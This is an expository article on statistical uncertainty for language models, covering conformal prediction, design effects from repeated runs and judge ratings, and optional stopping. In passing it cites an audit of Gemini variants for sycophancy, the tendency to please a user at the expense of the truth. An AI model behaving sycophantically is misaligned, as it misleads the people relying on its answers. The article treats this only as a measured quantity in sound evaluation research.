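# Uncertainty guarantees for language models under repeated and adaptive use

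## What an independent-sample guarantee promises

An uncertainty guarantee for a language model is a statement about the model's errors, together with a probability that the statement holds. A hospital that wants a model to summarise letters, for example, needs to know how often the model makes mistakes, and may also want a warning when a particular answer is doubtful. The standard statistical tool for the first need is a confidence interval, which gives a range for the error rate. For the second it is conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

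Both tools rest on an assumption about where the data come from. The simplest version is that the observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and none carries information about the others. This is often a fair approximation for a benchmark (a fixed collection of test questions with known answers), but seldom for a model in daily use. To see what goes wrong in daily use, we first need to know what the two guarantees promise when the assumption holds, which is somewhat less than many people suppose.

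### A range for an error rate

Suppose a tester puts $n$ questions to a model and marks each answer right or wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of such tests, starts from a supposition: the questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions that the test might have contained. The target is the model's error rate $p$ over that whole population. The observed rate $\hat p$ estimates it, and the standard error, which measures how far $\hat p$ typically strays from $p$, gives a 95% interval:

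$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If a model answers 40 of 400 questions wrong, its observed error rate is 10%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 7.1% to 12.9%.

The 95% describes the procedure that produces the interval. If many testers each drew 400 fresh questions and computed an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain $p$. Statisticians call this proportion the coverage. Readers often mistake it for the probability that the one interval they have contains $p$. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova discuss this confusion in *Position* (2025), a paper on error bars for small benchmarks.

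Independence enters at one identifiable point. Let $e_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(e_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(e_i,e_j)\Big]$$

For independent answers, every covariance is zero, so the second sum disappears and only $p(1-p)/n$ remains. If errors tend to occur together, the covariances are positive. Because 400 answers have 400 variances and 159,600 covariances, even a slight tendency to err together can make the second sum larger than $p(1-p)/n$.

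The interval has two weaknesses unrelated to dependence. First, it relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve, so it can be unreliable when there are few observations. In simulations with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Second, with 20 right answers out of 20, the formula fails and gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, an alternative they recommend for such data, runs from about 84% to 100% in that case.

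The other weakness is that the interval may not describe the kind of accuracy a reader has in mind. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the American standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The simple interval is valid for the wider universe. It is too wide for the fixed benchmark because it includes uncertainty from sampling questions, even though the questions are fixed.

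### A set that contains the right answer

Split conformal prediction addresses a single answer, whereas an error rate describes a model in general. The method needs a score and a calibration set (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). The score $s(x,y)$ is larger the worse answer $y$ seems to fit question $x$. For a multiple-choice question, it can be one minus the probability that the model gives to option $y$. The calibration set consists of $n$ labelled examples that the developer holds back from training.

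The developer picks a tolerated rate of misses $\alpha$, say 0.1, and computes the score of the right answer for every calibration example. Sorted in increasing order, these scores supply the threshold: it is the $k$-th smallest of them, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, the method returns every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. With 100 calibration examples and $\alpha=0.1$, $k$ is 91. If the 91st smallest score happens to be 0.85, the set for a new question holds every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. That may be one option or all four. With fewer than nine examples, $k$ exceeds $n$ and no threshold exists, so the method has to return every possible answer.

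The set contains the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. This condition is weaker than requiring i.i.d. data. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next. A developer who shuffles a fixed pool of questions and calibrates on one half makes the two halves exchangeable.

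The proof is short. Let $S_1,\dots,S_n$ be the calibration scores and $S_{n+1}$ the score of the right answer to the new question. Nobody knows $S_{n+1}$ yet, but the argument uses only its rank. If the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new one is as likely to be the smallest as the second smallest, and so on up to the largest, so each rank has probability $1/(n+1)$. The new score falls at or below the $k$-th smallest calibration score, $S_{(k)}$, exactly when its rank among all $n+1$ is $k$ or lower. Hence

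$$P(S_{n+1}\le S_{(k)})=\frac{k}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha$$

and the event on the left is the event that the answer set contains the right answer. The rule for $k$ uses $n+1$ where one might expect $n$ because the new question counts as a member of the group. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. Without ties, it exceeds $1-\alpha$ by less than $1/(n+1)$, so the method is not buying its guarantee with great excess caution.

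The argument holds whatever the quality of the model. A poor model gets the same coverage as a good one, but its sets are larger, sometimes too large to be useful. The argument does require that the new question be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ordering.

Listing every candidate answer is feasible when a question has four options, but not when the answer is free text. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) instead draw answers from the model one at a time and calibrate the rule for when to stop, so that the resulting set contains at least one acceptable answer with high probability. They too assume that the calibration prompts and the new prompt are i.i.d.

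### What the average conceals

The probability in the conformal theorem is marginal, meaning that it averages over everything random in the set-up, including the draw of the new question. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, and the prediction sets contain the right answer for 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Overall coverage is then exactly 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds even though a user who asks only hard questions gets 70% coverage.

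The guarantee's probability is also taken over the draw of the calibration set, which is easier to overlook. It describes repeated trials in which every new question comes with a fresh calibration set. In practice, a developer calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for thousands of queries. The coverage those queries receive varies from one possible calibration set to another, but, as *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) stresses, it is fixed once calibration is complete. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that marginal validity means the method works on average across researchers who start from different data sets, so it tells any one of them rather little about the system they have built.

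For i.i.d. data one can work out how much luck is involved. Let $F(q)$ be the proportion of future questions whose right answer scores at or below $q$. The coverage that a threshold delivers is then $F(S_{(k)})$. If the scores are continuous, passing them through $F$ turns them into $n$ independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, whatever the model and the task. The coverage is therefore the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform draws, and that quantity follows a well-known law:

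$$\text{coverage given the calibration set}\;\sim\;\mathrm{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k)$$

When $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ is a whole number, the true coverage has mean $1-\alpha$ and variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$ across calibration sets. For $\alpha=0.1$, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 100 calibration examples and about 1 point with 1,000. The marginal theorem fixes only the mean of this distribution, but how often a developer gets a bad calibration set depends on its lower tail. With 100 examples, about one calibration set in eighteen leaves the true coverage below 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) starts its analysis from this dependence on the lower tail.

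Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculated how many calibration examples a developer needs to be 95% sure that long-run coverage lies close to a nominal 90%. Coming within 5 percentage points takes 128 examples, within 1 point takes 3,448, and within half a point takes 13,821. Labels from doctors or lawyers are expensive, so many applications will have to accept the wider margins.

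Reusing one calibration set also makes the errors on different queries dependent, even if the queries themselves are independent, because every query faces the same threshold. If the threshold came out too low, it is too low for all of them. Marques gives an exact formula for how the chance of coverage changes as results come in. With 99 calibration examples and $\alpha=0.1$, the chance that the first set contains the right answer is 90% before any query arrives. After ten misses in a row, the chance for the eleventh is $90/110$, about 82%. The misses don't affect later queries, but the chance falls because they are evidence that the threshold came out too low.

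Bates and colleagues proved that the correlation between any two tests that share a calibration set is exactly $1/(n+2)$, and the same is true of any two coverage results. With 100 calibration examples this is less than 0.01, but the covariances add up over many queries. Over 10,000 queries, the i.i.d. formula implies that observed coverage should have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points around the target, whereas the true figure is about 3 points. Nearly all of that variation comes from the calibration draw, and further queries will not reduce it. The correlation also affects methods that pool many results. Fisher's combination test, a classical way of merging many tests into one, should raise a false alarm 5% of the time at the usual setting. Bates and colleagues showed that it does so 20.5% of the time when there are three times as many test points as calibration points and both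 numbers are large.

A developer can ask for a stronger guarantee, under which coverage on future questions is at least $1-\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. Quach and colleagues state their guarantee in this calibration-conditional form. It requires a more cautious threshold. With 1,000 calibration examples, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the developer has to use about the 916th smallest score, compared with the 901st under the marginal rule. That seems a small change for a stronger guarantee. But the derivation assumes i.i.d. data, and Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that exchangeability alone does not ensure the guarantee holds.

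### Four ways in which deployed use breaks the assumption

All of this presupposes questions that arrive as if from a shuffled deck. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, a discussion written in June 2026 for the journal *The American Statistician*, offers a more realistic picture of a model at work. Each completed interaction is a triple

$$X_t=(P_t,R_t,U_t)$$

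where $P_t$ is the prompt at stage $t$, including any context that comes with it, $R_t$ is the model's response, and $U_t$ is whatever feedback follows from a user, a software tool or the surroundings. The history $H_t=(X_1,\dots,X_t)$ is everything observed so far. Someone, or some program, may choose the next prompt in the light of that history. The response then comes from a distribution $Q_t(\cdot\mid P_t,H_{t-1})$, which depends on the prompt and on the past, and which carries its own index $t$ because the model, its settings or its sources may themselves change.

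A benchmark run is the special case in which all these complications are absent. The prompts come from one distribution regardless of what happened before, and $Q_t$ is the same at every stage and does not depend on the history. Xie argues that exchangeability is hard to justify in deployment because users adapt to earlier responses, tools create feedback loops, and updates shift the model's behaviour. These problems undermine different steps of the arguments above, so it is useful to consider four of them separately.

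Observations may be dependent because they share a cause. If a lawyer asks a model ten questions about one contract and the model has misread a clause, several answers are wrong together, and the covariances that the simple interval sets to zero are positive. Miller points out that several answers to the same question violate independence in the same way. The design effect is the factor by which such grouping inflates the variance of an average. Dependence also affects conformal thresholds. Suppose a developer has a model answer each of 12 calibration questions five times, gets five identical scores per question, and counts 60 examples. The rule with $\alpha=0.1$ selects the 55th smallest score, which is the 11th smallest of the 12 distinct ones. A new question's score falls at or below it with probability $11/13$, or about 85%, instead of the promised 90%.

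Guarantees can also fail when people look at results before deciding when to stop or what to keep. If a user regenerates an answer until one looks right, the model's overall error rate need not apply to the answers kept, because they are not a random sample of its responses. A similar problem arises when a tester adds questions until the interval excludes an unwelcome value, since the formula assumes that $n$ was fixed in advance. Statisticians call this optional stopping. Choosing after looking also invalidates the conformal proof, even when the underlying data are exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a developer who picks whichever of two models has the lower error on the calibration set, then uses the threshold computed for that model on the same set. The calibration scores helped determine the choice and the new score did not, so the $n+1$ scores are no longer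 interchangeable. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which builds answer sets from several models that debate a question in rounds, acknowledges a related limit. Its guarantee holds separately for each round specified in advance, but not for a round at which somebody stopped because the debate seemed finished.

In a longer exchange, later steps depend on earlier ones. If a travel assistant gets the departure date wrong by a day in its second message, the hotel, hire car and restaurant bookings will all be wrong by a day too. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, 2025) measured this general tendency in more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. Across six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the instructions arrived over several turns than in a single message, and models that made a mistake tended not to recover.

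That comparison does not by itself show that a model's own earlier words cause the harm, because information that arrives piecemeal is harder to use anyway. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took finished conversations, replaced the model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged", replayed the same user messages and had the model write its last answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller controlled group, the gain was 0.069. It was 0.068 when the filler matched the length of the original replies, so a shorter context does not explain the gain.

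The average effect is small but concentrated. Among 237 conversations that the researchers selected because performance had dropped, 63.7% contained at least one reply whose removal improved the result. Because of that selection, we can infer little from this percentage about conversations in general. The study also kept the user's messages fixed, so it measured only the direct effect of old replies on new ones. In real use, a reply also affects what the user writes next.

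The guarantee now needs to cover the trajectory, meaning the whole conversation or agent run taken as one object, because that is what the traveller cares about. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for models that act through tools, notes that applying split conformal prediction separately at each step gives no guarantee for the trajectory. Even if the set at each step had a 90% chance of containing the right answer, the chance that all the sets did over ten steps would be only 35% if the misses were independent. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

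Finally, the distribution may change after calibration. A firm calibrates a tax assistant on last year's enquiries, the law changes in April, and the enquiries change with it. *From Debate to Decision* gives the example of calibrating on one year's exam and testing on another's, and guards against it by splitting the data at random. The split makes the calibration and test data exchangeable within the experiment, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to the next year's exam. The effect on coverage depends on what changes. If the share of hard questions rises from 20% to 60% for the earlier system, which covers 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones, overall coverage drops from 90% to 80%. This happens even though the model and threshold are the same and the questions are still independent of each other. The provider may also replace the model itself, in which case the old calibration scores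 no longer describe the system in use, and even the separate coverage figures for easy and hard questions are out of date.

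## Running the same coding problems five times

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may solve a programming problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Many testers therefore run each problem several times and average the results. Running 99 problems five times each gives 495 verdicts, but the five verdicts on one problem tend to agree because they share that problem's difficulty. Putting $n=495$ into the simple formula for an error rate would wrongly treat all the verdicts as independent.

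In March 2026, for *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models from five providers solve the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, in Python. Each model made five attempts at each problem under a detailed prompt and five under a minimal one. An attempt counted as a success only if LeetCode's judging software accepted the program after running it against hidden tests. The researchers dropped one problem because a provider returned no response to five requests, which left 99 problems and 15,840 judged runs. The figures below are for the detailed prompt, and the medians exclude two models whose settings the researchers could not hold constant.

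### Where the variance comes from

Let $p_i$ be the chance that a model solves problem $i$ on any one run. Across problems, $p_i$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$. The outcome on a single problem also varies randomly between runs, with variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, and $\mu_w$ is the average of this variance over problems.

Now average $R$ runs on one problem. If the runs are independent once the problem is given, the luck shrinks to $\mu_w/R$. The problem's difficulty stays the same however often the model tries, so $\sigma_b^2$ does not shrink at all. The final score averages over $N$ independently drawn problems, which gives

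$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

The intraclass correlation is the share of a single run's variance that lies between problems:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\mu_w}$$

It is 0 if every problem is equally hard for the model, and 1 if the model either always solves a problem or always fails it. A tester who pools all $NR$ runs as if they were independent uses the variance $(\sigma_b^2+\mu_w)/(NR)$. Dividing the true variance by this pooled one gives the design effect:

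$$\frac{(\sigma_b^2+\mu_w/R)/N}{(\sigma_b^2+\mu_w)/(NR)}=\frac{R\sigma_b^2+\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2+\mu_w}=1+(R-1)\rho$$

Zhou and colleagues estimated $\rho$ at 0.78 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which gives a design effect of about 4.1 for five runs. Dividing the 495 runs by 4.1 gives an effective sample size of about 121, so five attempts at each of 99 problems measure the model's general ability about as precisely as single attempts at 121 problems would. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so pooling makes it too small by a factor of about 2.

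### Why one interval errs in both directions

The pooled interval is too narrow for one purpose and too wide for another. The widths below, in percentage points, are for 95% intervals for three of the models.

| Model | Score | Pooled runs | New problems like these | These 99 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

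Across the 14 models in the summary figures, the pooled interval was too narrow for new problems by a median factor of 2.05 and too wide for the fixed set by a median factor of 1.96.

Pooling the runs adds $\sigma_b^2/(NR)$ to the variance for differences in difficulty between problems. This is too small for estimating performance on new problems, where the term should be $\sigma_b^2/N$ because rerunning the $N$ sampled problems does not add new ones. It is too large for estimating performance on these 99 problems, where the term should be zero because the problems are fixed. In simulated data resembling three of the models, nominal 95% pooled intervals contained the success rate on new problems only 60% to 72% of the time, but contained the rate on the fixed set at least 99.6% of the time.

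A tester therefore has to decide what to measure before choosing a formula. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on questions like them. A team checking whether an update has damaged a model's performance on the team's own test suite can reasonably care about benchmark accuracy. A company choosing a model to write next year's software cares about generalized accuracy, because nobody has written those problems yet, and most readers of a leaderboard probably do too.

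The LeetCode leaderboard is of little help for that second use. Zhou and colleagues compared each model with the one ranked just below it, resampling the same problems for both so that an unusually hard sample would lower both scores. At the 95% level, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs remained unresolved, including those among the top three models. The three resolved pairs were about 7 to 8 points apart, and every other gap was 5.5 points or less. The researchers did not correct for testing 15 pairs at once, and a correction could only have left more pairs unresolved. The models in an unresolved pair may still differ, but the data do not show which is better.

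Whether one model is clearly better than another can depend on whether they are compared on the problems tested or on new ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite beat Qwen-Plus by 5.5 points, but the comparison for new problems could not distinguish that gap from zero. For the 99 problems tested, the published interval widths imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so Flash-Lite was clearly better on those problems. NIST reports the same pattern on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, where some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

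Zhou and colleagues used the newest problems available, so their sample is every problem from one window of time, not a random draw from a defined population of "questions like these". The wider interval shows what the uncertainty would be if the problems had been drawn at random from such a population. It doesn't account for the possibility that LeetCode will set harder problems next year.

### How far more runs can help

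Letting $R$ grow without limit removes $\mu_w/R$ and leaves $\sigma_b^2/N$. Compared with a single run per problem, unlimited repetition therefore reduces the variance by a factor of at most

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2+\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2}=1+\frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2}=\frac{1}{\rho}$$

For the median model this ceiling was 1.34, so no amount of repetition could narrow the interval for new problems by more than about 14%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ceiling, 1.71, which corresponds to 23%. The 1.71 is an estimate from 99 problems, and its 95% interval runs from 1.41 to 2.28, which corresponds to a narrowing of between 16% and 34%.

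The ceiling is low because few problems were of middling difficulty. On average, each of the 16 models solved a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five for 80% of the problems, which left little variation between runs for repetition to average out. Miller works through a different case, in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. There $\sigma_b^2=1/12$ and $\mu_w=1/6$, the ceiling is 3, and unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 42%. The 23% figure should not be assumed to hold for other benchmarks. It may not even hold for newer models on this one, since the three highest-scoring models among the 14 all had ceilings above 1.5, while the three lowest-scoring had ceilings of 1.15 or less.

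The result also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low value, 0.3. A higher one would probably make runs vary more, so repeating them would remove more noise. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to get rid of this variation. In a true-or-false test with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero turns every rate above one half into certain success and every rate below it into certain failure. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is as noisy as before, but all the noise now comes from differences between questions, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

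Whether to repeat at all is partly a matter of cost. If new problems were free, the best use of a budget would be one run on each of as many problems as possible. Suppose instead that a new, checked problem costs $c_p$ and one model run costs $c_g$. A budget $B$ then buys $N=B/(c_p+Rc_g)$ problems. Putting this into the variance formula and minimising over $R$ gives

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu_w\,c_p}{\sigma_b^2\,c_g}}$$

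On the LeetCode data, five runs is the best choice when a problem costs about as much as 88 runs (or 73, depending on how one averages over the models). A problem that an expert has to write and check could easily cost more. The exact number of runs matters little because the variance changes slowly around the optimum. If problems cost ten times as much, staying at five runs would make the interval only 1.3% wider than using the best number of runs.

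A better reason to run each problem at least twice is that a single run, although enough for a valid interval for new problems, cannot separate $\sigma_b^2$ from $\mu_w$. It therefore gives no estimate of $\rho$, the ceiling or the interval for the fixed set. To get these estimates, Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs, with the rest of the money spent on more problems.

### Ten ratings of one item

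Testers often use models as judges as well as subjects, and they may ask a model for several verdicts on each item in the hope that its mistakes will average out. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this on seven models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each model judged whether candidate answers to 250 reasoning questions were correct, ten times per item under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments. They measured the correlation between repeated verdicts separately for right and wrong answers, because pooling the two would have made a good judge's verdicts look highly correlated merely because it could tell them apart.

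On the 150 items from the easier of two benchmarks, the intraclass correlation lay between 0.50 and 0.93. The effective number of ratings for one item is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

where $N$ now counts the ratings of that item. Ten ratings were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $N$ shows what further ratings can add:

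$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\frac{1}{N}+\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\rho}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{\rho}$$

This is the same $1/\rho$ limit that caps the value of repeated coding runs. For Qwen3-1.7B, the judge whose ratings are least correlated, the limit is 1.99 independent ratings. Three of its ratings are worth 1.50 independent ones, ten are worth 1.81, and twenty are worth 1.89. The limit and the value for twenty ratings are extrapolations that assume every pair of ratings of an item is equally correlated.

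Ignoring the correlation can also bias the estimates themselves. A common statistical model estimates a judge's error rates from its repeated verdicts, without human labels, by assuming that the verdicts are independent given the true answer. A judge that misunderstands an item can give the same wrong verdict ten times, but under that assumption such agreement suggests a nearly perfect judge. Anyone who stops sampling once repeated answers agree faces the same problem. When Zhang and Martinez checked the estimated rates against human labels, the model had underestimated the judges' total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and benchmark, by a median of 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the rate of false acceptances never contained the right value.

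The proposed correction lets each item have its own acceptance rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. It adds one parameter, $\rho$, and needs at least five ratings per item for reliable estimates. On the easier benchmark, it raised the coverage for false acceptances from zero to 90%. On the harder one, coverage reached only 57%, mostly because some judges accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, which violates an assumption of the method. Even when that assumption holds, strong correlation can reduce coverage. In simulations with $\rho=0.75$ and ten ratings per item, nominal 95% intervals for the total error rate contained the true value only 56% of the time. Several of the real judges were more correlated than that, so the correction is a large improvement but still falls well short of its nominal guarantee.

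A weak correlation can reduce the effective sample size by a comparable factor when the groups are large. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) audited eight variants of Google's Gemini for sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of the truth. Every variant answered the same 350 prompts under three sets of instructions, giving 8,830 responses, about 25 per prompt. The intraclass correlation by prompt was only 0.171, far below the values for the coding problems. But with groups of 25, the design effect is 5.15 and the effective sample size is about 1,716. Collecting more responses to the same prompts would not have helped much, because at this correlation the effective sample size for 350 prompts cannot exceed about 2,050.

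Keough concludes that the intervals in the audit are about 2.3 times too narrow but does not recompute them. The main findings probably hold, because a test that compared the three generations of Gemini prompt by prompt still found a very clear difference between them. The factor of 2.3 applies to an average over all the responses. Differences between models that answer the same prompts are less affected, because much of the shared difficulty cancels out.

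### Corrections that respect the grouping

The simplest correction for repeated runs is to average the runs on each problem and treat the averages as the data. With 99 problems, the standard error is the standard deviation of the 99 averages divided by $\sqrt{99}$. This method doesn't require an estimate of $\rho$, because the variance of the averages already includes both $\sigma_b^2$ and $\mu_w/R$.

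Clustered standard errors handle more general groupings, such as several different questions about one passage of text. Social scientists developed the technique, and Miller brought it to the testing of language models in November 2024. Let $d_{ic}$ be the score of answer $i$ in cluster $c$ minus the overall average, and let $n$ be the number of answers. Except in very small samples, the formula amounts to

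$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2\approx\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\Big(\sum_i d_{ic}\Big)^2$$

Multiplying out each square gives two kinds of terms. The squared deviations of single answers would yield the simple standard error on their own. The products of different deviations from the same cluster estimate the covariances that the simple formula leaves out. When answers in the same cluster tend to be better or worse than average together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If every problem has the same number of runs, the result is practically the same as from averaging each problem's runs. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The factor was 1.88 for 250 mathematics questions that each appear in ten languages, but only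 1.10 for another reading test, RACE-H. Evidently, questions that share a passage are not always strongly correlated, so the correlation is worth measuring.

Zhou and colleagues used a two-level bootstrap to simulate drawing a new benchmark. It draws 99 problems at random from the 99 available, allowing repeats, then draws five runs at random from each drawn problem's five, again allowing repeats. The average of all these runs is one simulated score, and the interval spans the middle 95% of 2,000 such scores. The procedure double-counts a little of the run-to-run variation, but in simulation its intervals covered the true rate between 94.9% and 95.6% of the time.

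All three methods use the sample to estimate how much questions differ, so they need a fair number of groups. A tester who draws only five passages may by chance get no hard ones, and the data then contain no sign that hard passages exist. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small clustered benchmarks, with at most 100 questions, and found that intervals based on clustered standard errors did not reach their stated coverage when data were scarce. Only a hierarchical Bayesian model had the right coverage at every size they tried.

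That model gives each cluster its own success rate and assumes that these rates scatter around an overall rate by an unknown amount. It starts from a prior, a distribution over the plausible values of the overall rate and the scatter. It then weights each pair of values by how well the pair explains the observed results, and reports the range that holds 95% of the resulting probability for the overall rate. With few clusters, the data leave the scatter very uncertain, so the interval widens. The test favoured this method because the simulated data came from the same model and prior that it assumes. When the data did not match the prior, coverage was still generally no lower than that of the simpler intervals. The advantage shrinks as the number of clusters grows. In the LeetCode simulations, with 99 problems, ordinary clustered intervals covered the true rate 92.7% to 94.9% of the time.

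The effective sample size should not be put into an interval meant for small counts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the exact binomial interval requires a whole number of independent trials. An effective sample size is usually fractional and comes from an approximation to the variance. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval on the actual counts alongside an interval that models the correlation directly.

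A safety test of Anthropic's Claude 2 shows why the unit of those counts matters too. Anthropic reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal in 4 of 328 cases. If each case is a prompt, the exact 95% interval for the rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and users receive single responses. As Kaur notes, the report does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so no statistical correction can recover the rate users would experience.

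Official guidance has moved towards models with an explicit term for each question. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) advocate generalized linear mixed models, which treat question difficulty as a random quantity and estimate how widely it varies. NIST tested them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. They gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but required more assumptions about the data. They also separate variance between questions from variance between runs of the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, but they were more consistent from run to run on questions about simple tables than on questions about logical fallacies, while the table questions varied more in difficulty.

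Such statistical models can misstate uncertainty if a tester leaves out the question term. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions and at first grouped the questions only by subject. The standard error for the difference between two models was 1.57 percentage points. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30, because the analysis then accounted for both models having faced the same hard questions. In this case, leaving out the term made the interval too wide. Of the 15 possible pairs, five appeared to differ in separate tests, but only three still did after a correction for making 15 comparisons. Selecting the best-scoring system raises a similar problem on a larger scale.

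NIST says that no single formula suits every evaluation and asks testers to state which accuracy they are measuring. Its practical instructions for running benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, are less settled. The first draft was open to public comment until 31 March 2026, and NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, still cited that draft in July in its *Best Practice* (2026). The network advises testers to run several trials per item, both to reduce uncertainty and to measure how much the results vary, but does not prescribe an interval. On a benchmark like the LeetCode one, measuring variation is a much better reason for repeated trials than reducing uncertainty.

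### When repeated runs are not independent

The split between $\sigma_b^2$ and $\mu_w$ assumes that runs are independent once the problem is given. Caching by the provider can break this assumption. If the provider saves its first response to a request and returns that copy the next four times, the tester sees five identical verdicts and concludes that the model is perfectly consistent. The estimate of $\mu_w$ falls to zero, $\rho$ rises to 1, and the interval for the fixed set of problems shrinks to zero width. The four repeated runs add no information, but the interval for new problems remains valid, because question averages and clustered errors use only the spread between problems and allow any dependence between runs of the same problem. In the LeetCode data, only Qwen-Turbo, with $\rho=0.95$, came close to the pattern expected from caching, which a consistent model would also produce.

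Drift in the service is harder to handle because it correlates results across different problems. NAAIMES warns that providers may change their configuration or serve a model at reduced numerical precision, and that outputs vary even at temperature zero because of how servers batch requests. If a fault lowers the success rate on every problem by three points on the day of the test, all 99 averages fall together. Neither clustering by problem nor adding more problems on the same day can detect this.

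Zhou and colleagues found no sign that results depended on the run number. Success rates differed by at most 1.4 percentage points between the runs numbered one to five, and runs with neighbouring numbers agreed no more often than others. But the researchers had submitted all five runs in one batch job, and the run numbers had no known relation to the order in which the provider processed them. The checks therefore could not have revealed a change over the hours that a job takes, or a saved response that the provider returned every time. To test for either, the researchers suggest recording the time of each request or interleaving the runs. A tester who spread the five runs over five days could at least see whether results differed between days.

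## Sampling answers until one looks settled

A common way to get a more reliable answer from a language model is to ask it the same question many times, have it reason afresh each time, and take the most frequent final answer. Wang and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 under the name self-consistency. Twenty samples are wasteful if the first eight all agree, and may be too few if the answers split three ways, so many systems keep sampling until one answer seems clearly ahead. This is called optional stopping, and error rates calculated for a fixed number of samples no longer hold under it.

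A tester could instead fix the number of votes in advance, but choosing that number requires knowledge that nobody has. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, give a sufficient number. If there are $k$ possible answers and the most probable one leads the next by a margin $\delta$, the vote picks the most probable answer with error at most $\varepsilon$ once

$$n\ge\frac{2}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{k-1}{\varepsilon}$$

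With four possible answers and $\varepsilon=0.05$, a lead of 50 percentage points requires 33 votes, and a lead of 20 points requires 205. The lead varies by question, and sampling is the only way to estimate it.

### Why repeated looks inflate the error

Suppose a tester names a candidate answer before sampling and tests whether the model gives it more than half the time. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a fresh answer matches the candidate. The null hypothesis is $\theta\le 1/2$, and the tester raises a false alarm by declaring a majority when it is true.

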